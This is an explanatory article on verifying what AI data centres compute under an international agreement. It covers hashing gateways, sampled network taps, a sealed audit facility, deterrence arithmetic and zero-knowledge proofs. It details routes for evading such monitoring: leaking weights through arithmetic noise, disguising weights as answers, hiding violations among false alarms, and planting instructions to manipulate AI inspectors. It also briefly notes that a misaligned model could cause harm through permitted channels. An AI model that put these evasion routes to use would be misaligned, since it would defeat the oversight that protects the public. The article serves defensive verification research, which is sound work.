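The hard disks for the operator's share would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Most of the disk space would hold formatting. At 4 bytes per token, the answers alone would need only about 25 petabytes, and software could recreate the rest when needed.

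The verifier's share also shrinks if each hash covers more packets. With 100 packets per hash, it falls to 2 petabytes, but each check takes more work. Suppose a hash covers 150 packets with one token each, and the model sends an answer of 120 tokens followed by one of 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so if the verifier challenges that hash, the operator has to produce the prompts for both answers. If one hash covered a whole month of packets, the operator would have to repeat a month of computation to answer a single challenge.

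When the verifier challenges a hash, the operator enters the original data into a sealed facility. Computers there rebuild the packets, check them against the hash and run the declared model on the same prompts to see whether it gives the same answers. The verifier learns whether the record passed but does not see the data.

### Fast and cheap on paper

A single link at a data centre's edge typically carries 100 gigabits per second, so the gateway has to process millions of packets every second. Hashing at this speed should not be difficult. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 12 hashing circuits could process about 410 gigabits per second and use only 13% of a mid-range FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture.

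The fixed sending schedule delays packets by 10 to 100 milliseconds. Users would hardly notice, since a model takes around 30 milliseconds to produce each token. A training run inside the data centre would not slow down, because the gradients never pass through the gateway.

Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre. He bases this on xAI's Colossus 1, which has 200,000 GPUs and cost about $9.3 billion, and assumes 100 times the expected traffic as a precaution. Handling that traffic would take about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000.

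This estimate covers only the parts that read and hash the traffic. The full gateway needs additional processors so that each side can check the other, but even at ten times the price it would cost only about 0.1% of the data centre. Storage is a larger expense, because the wasteful method would require about €45 million of disks for 200,000 GPUs. The estimate also leaves out guards, inspections and the facility that checks the records.

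Gateway failures could cost more than the parts. Cankaya assumes that a group of 256 GPUs earns $100,000 a day from users. At that rate, if a faulty gateway cut off all 200,000 GPUs for an hour, the operator would lose over $3 million.

None of these figures comes from a working device. Cankaya and colleagues state that "empirical validation of the setup is still required". They tested a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 1/2,500 of the speed needed for a single 100-gigabit link. Specialized hardware should be much faster, and other researchers have built a switch that cleans headers at 100 gigabits per second. The German stock exchange uses 60 FPGA-based devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. But each of these systems has a single owner whom everyone trusts, so they provide little evidence that the mutual checks would work.

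Cankaya and colleagues published the design in April 2026 and expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Nobody appears to have reported building one since. In the later working paper, Cankaya writes that the system of mutual checks still needs engineering validation and testing by simulated attackers. A header cleaner built directly into an FPGA's circuits would be harder to sabotage than a programmable switch, but nobody has built one yet.

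### What could still leave unseen

After the gateway has cleaned the headers and timing, the model's answers are by far the largest remaining risk. The replay has to tolerate small differences in GPU arithmetic, which could carry hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs at full capacity could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in less than three days.

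This is a worst case, because the operator would have to manipulate every answer. A cluster fully occupied with answering users also has no capacity left to train a hidden model, but an operator could train the model in one month and send it out over the next.

Exact replay would largely solve the problem, but the operator would have to record details such as the software version and how many requests the GPUs processed together. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software for its V4 model that is designed to give repeatable results with little loss of speed. Cankaya has reproduced a GPU's rounding errors in software for a model with 4 billion weights, but the program is a proof of concept and not yet efficient.

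Some outgoing data can't be replayed, including GPU temperatures, fan speeds and precise times. Cankaya and colleagues leave it to the agreement to limit how much of this data a data centre may send. The limit would affect the monitoring systems that engineers already use. StepFun's metrics server, for example, received nearly 6 million messages per training step, so a developer with similar traffic would probably have to keep its server inside the monitored area.

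The gateway is also useless if data can leave some other way. Inspectors would have to find every cable and watch the people and equipment that enter and leave. A technician could carry out a 1-terabyte model on a hard disk in minutes. Cankaya considers leaks through radio waves, sound or heat a minor risk with basic precautions. The fastest radio leak in Cankaya's survey carried about 1,000 bits per second over three metres in a laboratory, and at that speed the same model would take more than 250 years to leak.

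### Training behind the gateway

Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway for data centres whose traffic comes mainly from customers using a finished model. They acknowledge that it does not directly prevent hidden training, because the GPUs exchange gradients inside the data centre and the training data may already be there. The gateway also does not limit what an operator can hide in incoming traffic, since users may send any text or images they like.

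The operator would still have to get some benefit from the hidden model, and one way would be to send out the weights disguised as ordinary answers. The usual sampling is unlikely to catch this, because 1 terabyte of weights is less than a millionth of the 1,260 petabytes in the storage example. If false records made up 0.1% of the total, 3,200 random challenges would very probably expose them, but the same number would have only about a 0.3% chance of finding any of the disguised weights. A 90% chance would take nearly 3 million challenges, which may be feasible, since Cankaya expects automated systems to screen millions of workloads a day.

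The operator could instead use the model inside the data centre. If the model answered users in place of the declared one, a replay could expose the substitution. But a short result, such as a yes or no answer to an important question, might be small enough to get out undetected. Cankaya and colleagues therefore say the gateway needs to be combined with checks on how GPU time is used inside the data centre.

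For a declared training run, the hashes would give a dated record of the data that entered the building, so the operator could not later claim to have brought in different documents. The record would support the kind of training transcript that Shavit proposes, but it would not show which documents the run used or in what order. It would be even less informative about reinforcement learning, because much of the training data would never cross the edge.

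The gateway would be most useful against a run divided between several data centres, because the parts have to exchange data through the edge. In the earlier example of a model with 70 billion weights, each site would send 140 gigabytes of gradients every 42 minutes, or nearly 5 terabytes a day, and the operator would have to explain all of it. But if the whole run fits inside one data centre, this traffic never reaches the gateway. Cankaya says that to check the training itself, the verifier would need taps on the internal networks that carry gradients and snapshots, or a monitored perimeter large enough to enclose the entire run.

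## Network taps between accelerators and audits of sampled traffic

The links between machines in a cluster carry far too much data to store, so taps on them could keep only a sample. An auditor would then have to examine that sample without exposing the operator's secrets. So far, such systems are mainly proposals.

### What the internal links carry

Large clusters usually have separate networks for storage and compute, though some operators send part of the traffic over shared switches. The storage network connects the servers to the disks, so taps on it would record which datasets a run reads, which weights it loads and when it saves snapshots.

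The compute network connects the GPUs and carries gradients and activations (the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next). These numbers identify a computation very precisely, even though they have no obvious meaning to an observer. A gradient depends on the current weights and on everything in the batch, so two different runs would practically never produce the same one. If a verifier replays a declared step and gets the gradient that a tap recorded, the operator very probably told the truth about that step.

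Like a switch, a tap misses any traffic that stays on local links. Google links its AI chips, called TPUs, in groups that can exceed 9,000. In a research note on network taps, Cankaya warns that an entire frontier training run could finish inside one such group without sending any traffic through a tap on the links between groups.

The note compares the possible positions and estimates what taps there would cost as a share of the whole data centre, including its GPUs:

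| Position of the taps | What they record | Usual type of link | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage network | Datasets, loaded weights, snapshots | Fibre | 0.3% to 0.75% |
| Between groups of 256 GPUs | Gradients that copies of the model exchange | Fibre | About 0.2% |
| Between servers in a group | Activations and gradients of a divided model | Fibre, sometimes copper | Up to 1.5% |
| Inside a server or rack | The heaviest traffic, from splitting single layers | Copper | No estimate |

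The range for storage is wide because the note gives two estimates, 0.3% to 0.5% in the main text and 0.6% to 0.75% in an appendix.

### Splitting light, rebuilding electrical signals

Fibre is much easier to tap than copper. A passive splitter like those in the gateway diverts some of the light, say 10%, to the verifier's device and lets the rest continue. This adds no delay, but it weakens the signal that reaches the other end, and fast links can tolerate little loss.

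Engineers measure this loss in decibels, a scale on which 3 decibels means losing half the light. With imperfect connectors, one common type of link tolerates a loss of only 2.7 decibels. Four connectors use up about 1.4 decibels, and a 10% splitter with its joints uses up to 0.8. That leaves about half a decibel for the fibre itself and for lasers that weaken with age. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centres in which some links already received far less light than most. He expects even a loss of half a decibel to noticeably increase failures across a large cluster. Since one broken link can hold up a whole run, this could cost an operator more than the taps.

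Diverting 5% of the light instead of 10% leaves more for the link but halves the amount that reaches the verifier's receiver. On the fastest new links, that receiver would probably need an amplifier.

Short links often use multimode fibre, which has a wider core and works with cheaper lasers. Its losses leave even less spare light for a splitter, and no suitable amplifier exists for the wavelength it uses. The operator could replace it with single-mode fibre, which works over longer distances and which the industry is moving to anyway. This would add about 0.1% to the cost of a data centre if ordered from the start, and about 1% in an existing one.

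Splitting a signal this way doesn't work for electrical links. By the end of a fast copper cable, the signal is so distorted that a chip has to reconstruct it before anyone can copy it. A retimer does this and sends on a clean signal, which takes about 60 nanoseconds and probably longer at the highest speeds. The delay would add up because it affects every exchange over the link, and GPUs that share the work of a single layer exchange data many times per step.

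Alternatively, the manufacturer could change the switch chip inside the rack so it outputs a copy of selected traffic. This would not delay training, but only the manufacturer can do it. Retimer makers would have to cooperate too, because standard retimers do not pass their reconstructed data to an outside device. Cankaya expects either approach to take at least a year before manufacturing could start.

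More and more traffic is moving to copper. NVIDIA plans to follow its 72-GPU racks with a 576-GPU version, which the note says could train a model that counted as frontier in early 2026. To monitor such a run, the verifier would have to rely on the storage network and the edge.

### Why the taps can only sample

An 800-gigabit link carries 100 gigabytes per second and would fill a 1-terabyte drive in ten seconds. A cluster with 100,000 such links could carry 10 petabytes per second. A verifier that kept one-millionth of this traffic would still have to store 864 terabytes a day.

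Storing hashes instead of data, as the gateway does, would not solve the problem. Hashing all this traffic would take 200,000 FPGAs at 400 gigabits per second each, the rate in Cankaya's estimate for the edge. At $5,000 each, they would cost $1 billion, over a tenth of the price of xAI's Colossus 1. To answer challenges, the operator would also have to keep or exactly recreate 10 petabytes of data for every second of training.

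Full hashing is more realistic on the storage network, where traffic comes in short bursts. Figures from DeepSeek show peaks of about 40 gigabytes per second but an average of only 3, so many links could share the same hashing hardware as long as the operator doesn't run them all at full speed at once. The operator might need to keep the data only until the verifier's devices have checked it.

For the compute network, Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every link between groups of GPUs but reading only one link at a time. An optical switch would connect the links to an FPGA in random order, so the operator could not predict which one the verifier would read next. The equipment for a group of 256 GPUs would cost about $25,000, or 0.2% of the group's $12 million price. It would record around 0.01% of the traffic.

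The upper estimate of 1.5% is for taps closer to the GPUs, where the operator would probably have to replace fibre equipment. All these figures cover only parts, not the guards and inspections that would stop an operator from running a cable around the taps. They also assume the links can tolerate the lost light. The $25,000 doesn't seem to include disks. At 0.01%, each group would produce about 216 terabytes of samples a day, and at the disk prices in the gateway's storage estimate, storing a week of them would cost more than the taps.

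Supply could be a bigger obstacle than price. With one optical switch per group, fitting taps to the world's stock of AI chips, equivalent to 15 million H100 GPUs according to the note, would take about 58,600 switches. Manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023 and, by one forecast, will make just over 50,000 in 2029. Cankaya would therefore start with taps at the edge, then extend them to the storage network within about a year and to the compute network over several years.

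### What a sample misses

The chance that sampling misses hidden activity depends mainly on how long the activity lasts. Suppose a cluster carries 10 petabytes of traffic per second, and the taps keep a random one in every million 1-megabyte pieces. A secret job responsible for a thousandth of the traffic would leave about 864,000 pieces in the sample each day. But if an operator copied a 1-terabyte model across the network just once, the taps would have a 37% chance of keeping none of it.

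Sampling also means that the verifier can later challenge only the parts of the run that the tap recorded, whereas full hashing would let it challenge any moment.

A recorded sample of traffic is hard to interpret because a gradient from a forbidden model looks much like one from a permitted model, so the verifier must check whether the declared work accounts for the sample. Cankaya suggests that the operator label each transfer with the job, layer and training step, which would add almost nothing to the traffic. The verifier could then replay that step and compare the values. Without labels, it would have to search all the replay's intermediate results for a match.

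Baker and colleagues outline a protocol for using such samples:

1. Both sides examine the taps, and the verifier installs them on every AI chip or at a coarser level, such as one per server.
2. The taps store random samples of everything that enters or leaves, including kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU.
3. On chips that both sides have secured, the verifier runs some of these kernels again, to check that their instructions do what the operator says they do.
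4. The verifier then works out whether the cluster ran the declared program and nothing else.

Baker and colleagues call the last step an unsolved problem. The verifier could work out from the declared program which kernels and data to expect, perhaps using a compiler that both sides trust, or it could try to reconstruct the program from the kernels. Attaching a tap to each chip would provide the most evidence, but it would require modifying connections that carry terabytes per second and are built into the chip's package. Taps between servers are more practical but reveal less.

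Sampled traffic could make replay much harder to cheat. An operator might declare a "training" program that overwrites the weights with finished ones hidden in the training data. Replaying this program would reproduce the snapshot exactly, but its gradients would not match those the taps recorded during the real run. Baker and colleagues list agreement with tap records among several tests that could expose forged declarations, though they don't know which combination would be enough.

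For work that never leaves a rack, both they and Cankaya suggest filling the memory with random data and asking for parts of it back, much as Monfared and colleagues did on a single GPU. Doing this across a whole group of machines would interrupt training for tens of minutes if it covered only the fast memory, and for hours if it included the servers' own disks. An operator could cheat by storing the random data on another server, but the answer would then arrive one or two microseconds late. Cankaya knows of no experiment that has used such a delay to tell two servers apart.

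### Inside the sealed facility

In July 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a working paper in which Cankaya describes how a sealed facility could examine the operator's records without revealing them. The design places taps at the edge of a monitored group of machines, with internal taps optional. The examination would work in largely the same way for both.

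As with the gateway, the verifier receives only hashes. The operator keeps the data and also writes a manifest, a list of what each range of hashes contains, such as a file download or an answer to a customer. The verifier can use the manifest to decide what to challenge, but it doesn't have to believe it. A challenge then goes through these stages:

1. The verifier sends the chosen hashes into a sealed facility in the operator's data centre. The link works in one direction only, with a laser but no receiver at the verifier's end and a receiver but no laser at the other.
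2. The operator supplies the original data, along with the software versions and other details that a replay needs.
3. At least three small clusters examine the data separately. The operator trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each rebuilds the files, compares them with the hashes, repeats the computation and checks it against the agreed rules.
4. The clusters compare their results. A result leaves the facility only if they agree, and both sides receive it at the same time.

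If the audit finds no problems, the result might contain only the hashes the verifier sent in. The facility might need only three racks, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre. It also has to be more secure than a data centre, because it holds the operator's secrets next to computers that the verifier controls, and leaking even a few bits could matter.

Repeating the computation takes powerful GPUs, and neither side can be sure that they are free of sabotage. Cankaya therefore gives each side a small, simple computer to control its GPUs. This computer sends them the inputs but not the result that the operator claimed. A sabotaged GPU can't fake a match because it never receives that result. It could still return a wrong answer, which would look like a technical fault.

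Nuclear inspection offers a precedent for such a facility. Systems called CIVET and TRIS analyse the radiation from a warhead and show inspectors only whether the warhead passed, not the measurements themselves. The AI facility would be much harder to secure, because these systems analyse one kind of measurement, whereas it would have to run almost any program, including large parts of a training run.

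### Record now, examine later

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, the paper on the gateway, also leaves later stages to determine whether the recorded work was permitted. This separation helps because a tap has to process every packet as it arrives and sits on links that the operator depends on. If it only copies and hashes data, it can be a fixed circuit with no software to attack. The complicated processing takes place in the facility, which handles only a few samples and can process them more slowly.

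As long as the operator keeps the data, the verifier can also recheck old records with improved software, so an operator who cheats today has to evade tests written later. If the two sides agree on new rules, they can change the software in the facility without replacing any taps.

Some rules are easy to check automatically, such as whether a model is on an approved list. Others require judgement, such as whether a dataset teaches a model to design weapons, and Cankaya suggests using AI models as inspectors for those. An operator could try to manipulate such an inspector with instructions hidden in the data, and the inspector might leak secrets in its report. One protocol, Agentic Witnessing, limits what the inspector can leak by allowing only four answers: true, false, unsure and error.

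### An operator who must not be caught

These checks are far from perfect, but Cankaya argues that they don't have to be. The argument draws on the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell's work on covert adversaries, which cheat only if they expect to get away with it. A state has reason to train in secret only if it wants others to keep following the rules, because otherwise it could leave the agreement openly. Such a state has to avoid being caught even once.

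Let *G* be what the operator gains by cheating, *C* what it loses if it is caught and *d* the probability of being caught. Cheating does not pay if

*d* × *C* > *G*.

If the loss from getting caught is 20 times the gain from cheating, a detection probability of just over 5% is enough to deter cheating. The verifier also has many chances to detect a long training run. If each day of secret training carried an independent 1% risk of detection, the operator would have about a 60% chance of being caught within 90 days.

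The days may not be independent, though, because an operator can build a copy of the monitoring system and practise in secret until it finds a method that works reliably. Cankaya acknowledges this, but points out that the method would have to defeat every layer of checks at once, each time the operator used it. The argument also depends on *G* and *C*, which engineers cannot measure. A government that expected a secret model to give it a decisive military advantage might accept a high risk of detection, especially if it doubted that other states would punish it.

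### Cheating or malfunction

Detection deters cheating only if the verifier can distinguish cheating from malfunction. A hash might fail to match because someone changed the data, a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or the software has a bug. The agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every mismatch as a violation, but cheating would become safe if it accepted every excuse. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

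A check at the facility can fail in three ways. If the operator can't provide the data behind a hash, it has failed the challenge. If the replay gives a different result, the operator may have lied about the work or the settings, or something may have broken. If the three clusters disagree, no result leaves the facility, and the two sides have to find out why. The working paper calls for tests to learn which false alarms are typical, and for an agreed procedure in which the operator gradually discloses more until the cause is clear. It doesn't specify the details of that procedure.

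Readers discussed this problem in the comments on *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, the paper's version on the forum LessWrong. One argued that a cheater could let its violations be sampled, as long as it kept them similar to ordinary false alarms and waited until the verifier had learned to ignore such alarms.

This objection changes the calculation. If *a* is the probability that the verifier recognises a real violation among the false alarms, cheating does not pay only if

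*d* × *a* × *C* > *G*.

If the checks flag half of all violations but the verifier can prove only one in a hundred of those flagged, the probability of being caught is 0.5%, a tenth of what the earlier example required. The verifier's success rate could be this low if investigators had to sort through many false alarms. A facility that screened a million pieces of work a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce 1,000 false alarms daily.

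The critics were mainly objecting to AI inspectors, which are bound to make errors when they judge whether a use is forbidden. A list of approved models or a fixed limit on computation leaves less room for dispute. That seems a good reason to begin with simple rules, even though they cover fewer risks.

Another commenter would use coarse signals only as an early warning, not as proof. Inspectors would take a closer look if readings that cloud providers already collect suggested that a machine was "potentially training". The commenter disclosed an interest in such work.

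Mismatches that don't come from cheating will probably be more common in training than in inference. One reader called exact replay of every training run on a cluster a "re-engineering nightmare". Cankaya replied that much inference software already gives repeatable results, and the reader conceded the point for inference but not for training. Cankaya would start with checks on inference and rely on audits of finished models until training checks are ready.

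The deterrence argument is also incomplete because it covers only cheating by people. One commenter noted that a misaligned model could cause harm through permitted channels even if every hash and replay matched. Threats of punishment might not deter such a model either.

### Proofs without a sealed facility

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a facility that holds the operator's secrets. It proves mathematically that a computation was correct and reveals nothing about the private inputs. The operator would produce the proof on its own machines, and the verifier could check it without access to the weights or data.

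Producing the proof takes far more work than the original computation. A June 2026 comparison in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, describes several prototypes. One for inference, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on a single A100 GPU to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly, according to Cankaya. VeriLoRA, which handles a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights, needed about 250 seconds for one step on a model of the same size.

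Such speeds are useful for inference because the verifier can check a sample of requests. One hundred GPUs could produce proofs for about 11,000 requests a day. If all of these passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules, even on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. This calculation assumes a model with 13 billion weights. Cankaya estimates that each proof would take ten times as long for a model 100 times as large.

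Proving training is much further from being practical. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker's team that proofs would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. At that rate, a cluster would need 29 days to prove one 5-second step of its own training run. Sampling reduces the number of steps to prove, but not the computation needed to prove each one.

The existing prototypes also prove a slightly different computation from the one GPUs run. They use exact arithmetic, while GPUs round their results, so developers first have to convert the model to a suitable number format. A proof about the converted model therefore doesn't show that the GPUs produced the weights as claimed.

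Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a different design could avoid both problems. Before training, the developer would commit to the starting weights, the data and the model's structure. During training, the GPUs would hash six intermediate results per layer in every step. If the verifier challenged a step, the developer would repeat it on ordinary GPUs and prove only that the values match the earlier hashes and that randomly chosen parts of the calculation are correct. For a large matrix multiplication, for example, the proof would cover only some of the entries. If 1% of the entries were wrong, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong entry, however large the matrix.

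The researchers estimate that this would add between 2% and 10% to the cost of training. Most of that would pay for making the GPUs give repeatable results, which slowed a model with 7 billion weights by 1.6% to 8.2%. Storing the weights from the last 100 training steps of a model with 405 billion weights would take 81 terabytes, which is cheap by comparison. The estimate covers only the changes to training, not the cost of producing the proofs. They have not yet built the system and expect a working demonstration to take about three years.

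The design would still need network taps, because a developer could commit to a consistent record of a run that never took place. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore use taps between the servers as independent evidence. These taps would miss the links inside each server, and matching the packets on the network to the values in the calculation is still an open problem. If a developer splits single layers among GPUs, making the GPUs' exchanges repeatable with current software also reduces bandwidth by 64% to 89%. The first version would cover neither reinforcement learning nor mixture-of-experts models, so it could not verify a run like StepFun's.
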